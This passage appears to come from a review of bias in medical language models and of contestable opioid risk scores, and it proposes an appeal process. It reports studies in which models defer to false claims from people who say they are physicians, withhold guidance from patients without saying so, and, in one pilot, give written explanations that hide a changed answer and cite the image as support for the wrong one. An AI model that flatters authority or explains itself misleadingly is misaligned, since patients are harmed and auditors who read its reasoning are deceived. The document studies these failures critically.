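How a clinician words the patient's statement also matters. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models medical notes with the same clinical facts in neutral or stigmatizing language. One neutral note recorded that a patient "still has 10/10 pain", while the stigmatizing version described him as "insisting" on it. For a patient with sickle cell disease, the models chose among treatments ranging from ketorolac, a non-opioid, to a large dose of the opioid hydromorphone.

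A single stigmatizing sentence shifted the models toward less intensive treatment, and more sentences shifted them further. Language that cast doubt on the patient's report affected treatment more than language that blamed or insulted the patient. Stigmatizing language had a much larger effect than the patient's race, age or gender. The scale gave more points for more treatment, and the largest dose is not always the best, so the scores did not measure whether a choice was correct. Still, a word like "insists" is not a medical reason to change a dose. Asking the models to reason at greater length helped somewhat, and asking them to first rewrite the note in neutral language helped less.

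Rewriting worked better when the problem was how the patient spoke. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model retell 1,000 medical exam cases in a clinician's voice and in two patients' voices, one shaped by money worries and the other by family and tradition. Twelve small open models answered 63.5 percent of questions correctly in the clinician's voice and about 54 percent in the patients' voices. In one case, a patient said she did not see "phantoms or spirits", but most models chose a disease known for visual hallucinations.

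When the same models first rewrote the patient's account as a clinical summary, the gap fell by about half. But the rewritten versions sometimes contained invented details. An invented detail could stay in a patient's opioid record for years, so she should be able to read and correct the summary before anyone relies on it. The patients' versions were also more than twice as long as the clinical ones and were generated with different settings, so the difference in voice may not explain the whole gap.

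A model's response can also depend on who is speaking. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found that, in longer conversations, the odds of a model moving toward a user's false medical claim were 2.62 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was a layperson. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) discusses a benchmark in which five models gave more complete guidance when the same case came from a physician instead of a patient. When the models withheld information from patients, their responses did not identify what was missing or explain how to challenge the refusal.

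In a small pilot by Roy and colleagues, the strongest of four Claude models gave up a correct reading of a medical image in 10 of 13 cases after receiving a false statement attributed to a radiologist, but in only 1 of 13 when the same false finding came from a software tool. The radiologist's authority may not be the reason for the difference, because the statement was part of the conversation, while the tool's finding was data the model had requested. The models' written explanations almost never mentioned the conflict and often cited the image as support for the wrong answer. An auditor who read only those explanations could miss that the model had changed its answer.

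If models defer to medical charts in a similar way, a doctor's mistaken note could outweigh a patient's accurate correction. A model that always accepted the patient's account would be no safer, because some patients lie.

The choices a designer offers can change a model's opioid advice. Roy, Yu and Hernandez-Boussard (2026), in *Beyond Binary Audits*, asked four models how much hydrocodone to supply to patients recovering from surgery. An expert had judged one week's supply correct for every patient. When the options were one week or four, GPT-5.4 agreed with the expert 86 percent of the time. When "two weeks" and "none of the above" were added, agreement fell to 59 percent, although nothing about the patients had changed. Giving the models clinical guidelines reduced the average loss of accuracy but did not remove it. The models almost never refused opioids outright, so a test that counted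 only refusals would have missed the problem.

None of these studies tested a patient's explanation against an opioid risk score. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tests how models respond to patients' beliefs about a diagnosis, and it includes simulated patients that would be useful for such a test. One expresses vague doubt without giving a reason, and another asks only practical questions. A good opioid tool would change its estimate when a clinic confirmed that 15 prescribers worked there, but not when a patient just asked "Are you sure?" several times.

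### Frameworks for contestable AI

Since no design will prevent every error, some researchers have studied how people can challenge a result. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020), the philosophers Ploug and Holm argue that a patient needs information about the data the system uses, its possible biases, how well it performs, and how it and the clinicians divide the work. For an opioid score, that would include which prescriptions were counted, how accurate the score is for similar patients, and who decided to refuse the prescription.

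*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink et al., 2022) covers the whole system. It draws five features from earlier research: built-in safeguards, ways for people to control automated decisions, explanations, requests for human review, and tools that let outsiders scrutinize the system. It also recommends practices for developers, such as monitoring quality after release.

In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons and colleagues (2021) studied public responses to Australia's proposed AI ethics principles. Respondents disagreed about what contestability requires, but they generally saw it as a protection for individuals, similar to existing ways of contesting human decisions. This suggests that a process for contesting scores could borrow from ordinary appeals, which have notices, deadlines and reviewers who can change the outcome. All three works offer arguments or collect opinions, and none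 tests whether patients do better under a contestable system.

### A contestable opioid visit

Suppose the patient in Bamboo Health's worked example, who has a narcotic score of 632 and 15 prescribers at one clinic, goes to a new doctor. She takes oxycodone daily and has four days' supply left. The doctor sees the score and does not want to renew the prescription.

The clinician would first have to tell the patient that the score influenced him and show her the entries behind it. In Michigan, he could not give her a copy of the database report unless the law changed. The case for telling patients is strong, but it rests mainly on argument because no trial has shown that doing so leads to fewer wrongful refusals.

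The patient explains that all 15 prescribers work at the same clinic. The doctor records this next to the score, with the source and the result of any check: "Patient reports that all 15 prescribers work at one clinic. Clinic confirmed by phone." He avoids the words "claims" and "insists". Huang and colleagues' findings support neutral wording, at least for language models. Whether a stored explanation would change the next clinician's decision is untested. The software should not be a serious obstacle, because NarxCare can already display a state administrator's explanation of why a warning appeared.

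The software then recalculates the score with the 15 prescribers counted as one. By the earlier estimate, her narcotic score would fall to about 402, and the screen would show both scores and the assumption behind the difference. Narx Scores can be recalculated this way, but only the company could do the same for the Overdose Risk Score, because its coefficients are secret. Doctors might still fixate on the 632 after seeing the 402, but nobody has tested this.

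If the doctor still refuses, the case goes to a reviewer who can change the result, such as a pain specialist with authority to prescribe. A reviewer who could only give advice would not help a patient whose doctor already believes her but is afraid to prescribe. The reviewer's written decision might also give the doctor some protection. The closest evidence is from the STORM trial, where mandatory case reviews had mixed results, but those reviews were not appeals.

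The reviewer needs a deadline. Withdrawal from a short-acting opioid such as oxycodone can begin within a day of the last dose, so the 10 business days Oregon allows for correcting a record would be far too long. A decision before the patient's tablets run out would be reasonable. This suggestion rests on pharmacology and common sense, since no study has compared deadlines.

Until the decision, she would get a few days' supply at her usual dose, along with naloxone. There is a precedent in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, where patients who appeal promptly can generally keep an existing service until their hearing. The tapering studies support a temporary supply only indirectly, because they disagree with one another and did not test it. There should be exceptions, for example if she arrives heavily sedated. A patient who has never taken opioids has no treatment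 to continue, so she would need other pain relief while she waited.

Finally, the clinic or the state would track how often reviewers overturn refusals. Suppose clinicians refuse 1,000 patients because of a flag, 50 ask for a review and 20 succeed. That is 40 percent of disputed refusals and 2 percent of all refusals, but neither figure is the error rate. To estimate that rate, reviewers would also have to examine a random sample of the 950 undisputed refusals. If 10 percent of the 950 were wrong, there would be 115 errors in total, including the 20 overturned, and appeals would have caught about one in six. The method is statistically sound, but there is no evidence yet that such monitoring improves opioid care.

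### Cost, gaming and unequal appeals

Small practices and pharmacies have little staff time to spare for reviews. Even the Veterans Health Administration, with its specialist teams and a mandate, left most eligible patients without a documented review. Limiting reviews to patients who lose treatment because of a score would reduce the workload. If a state had a million patients in its database, about 10,000 would have narcotic scores of 600 or more. If a fifth of them asked for a half-hour review each year, the reviews would take 1,000 hours, or about half of one full-time job. The one-fifth figure is a guess, and the estimate leaves out the time needed to contact clinics and veterinarians.

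Some patients would learn which explanations work and use them falsely, which is a good reason to check explanations. Software could do part of the checking. NarxCare already lists each prescriber's name and address, so it could flag that 15 prescribers share a building even if the patient doesn't mention it. The doctor could then ask whether they work as one practice, since a shared address alone wouldn't prove it.

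The people most harmed by a refusal may be the least able to appeal. Someone in withdrawal may not manage a form, and someone who speaks little English may not understand the notice. Others will fear losing their only doctor if they complain. Kathryn at least had the skills to research her own case. Developers who retrained a model only on successful appeals would correct it mainly for patients with such skills. A pharmacist, relative or advocate should therefore be able to ask for a review on a patient's behalf, and the random checks should include patients who never complained.
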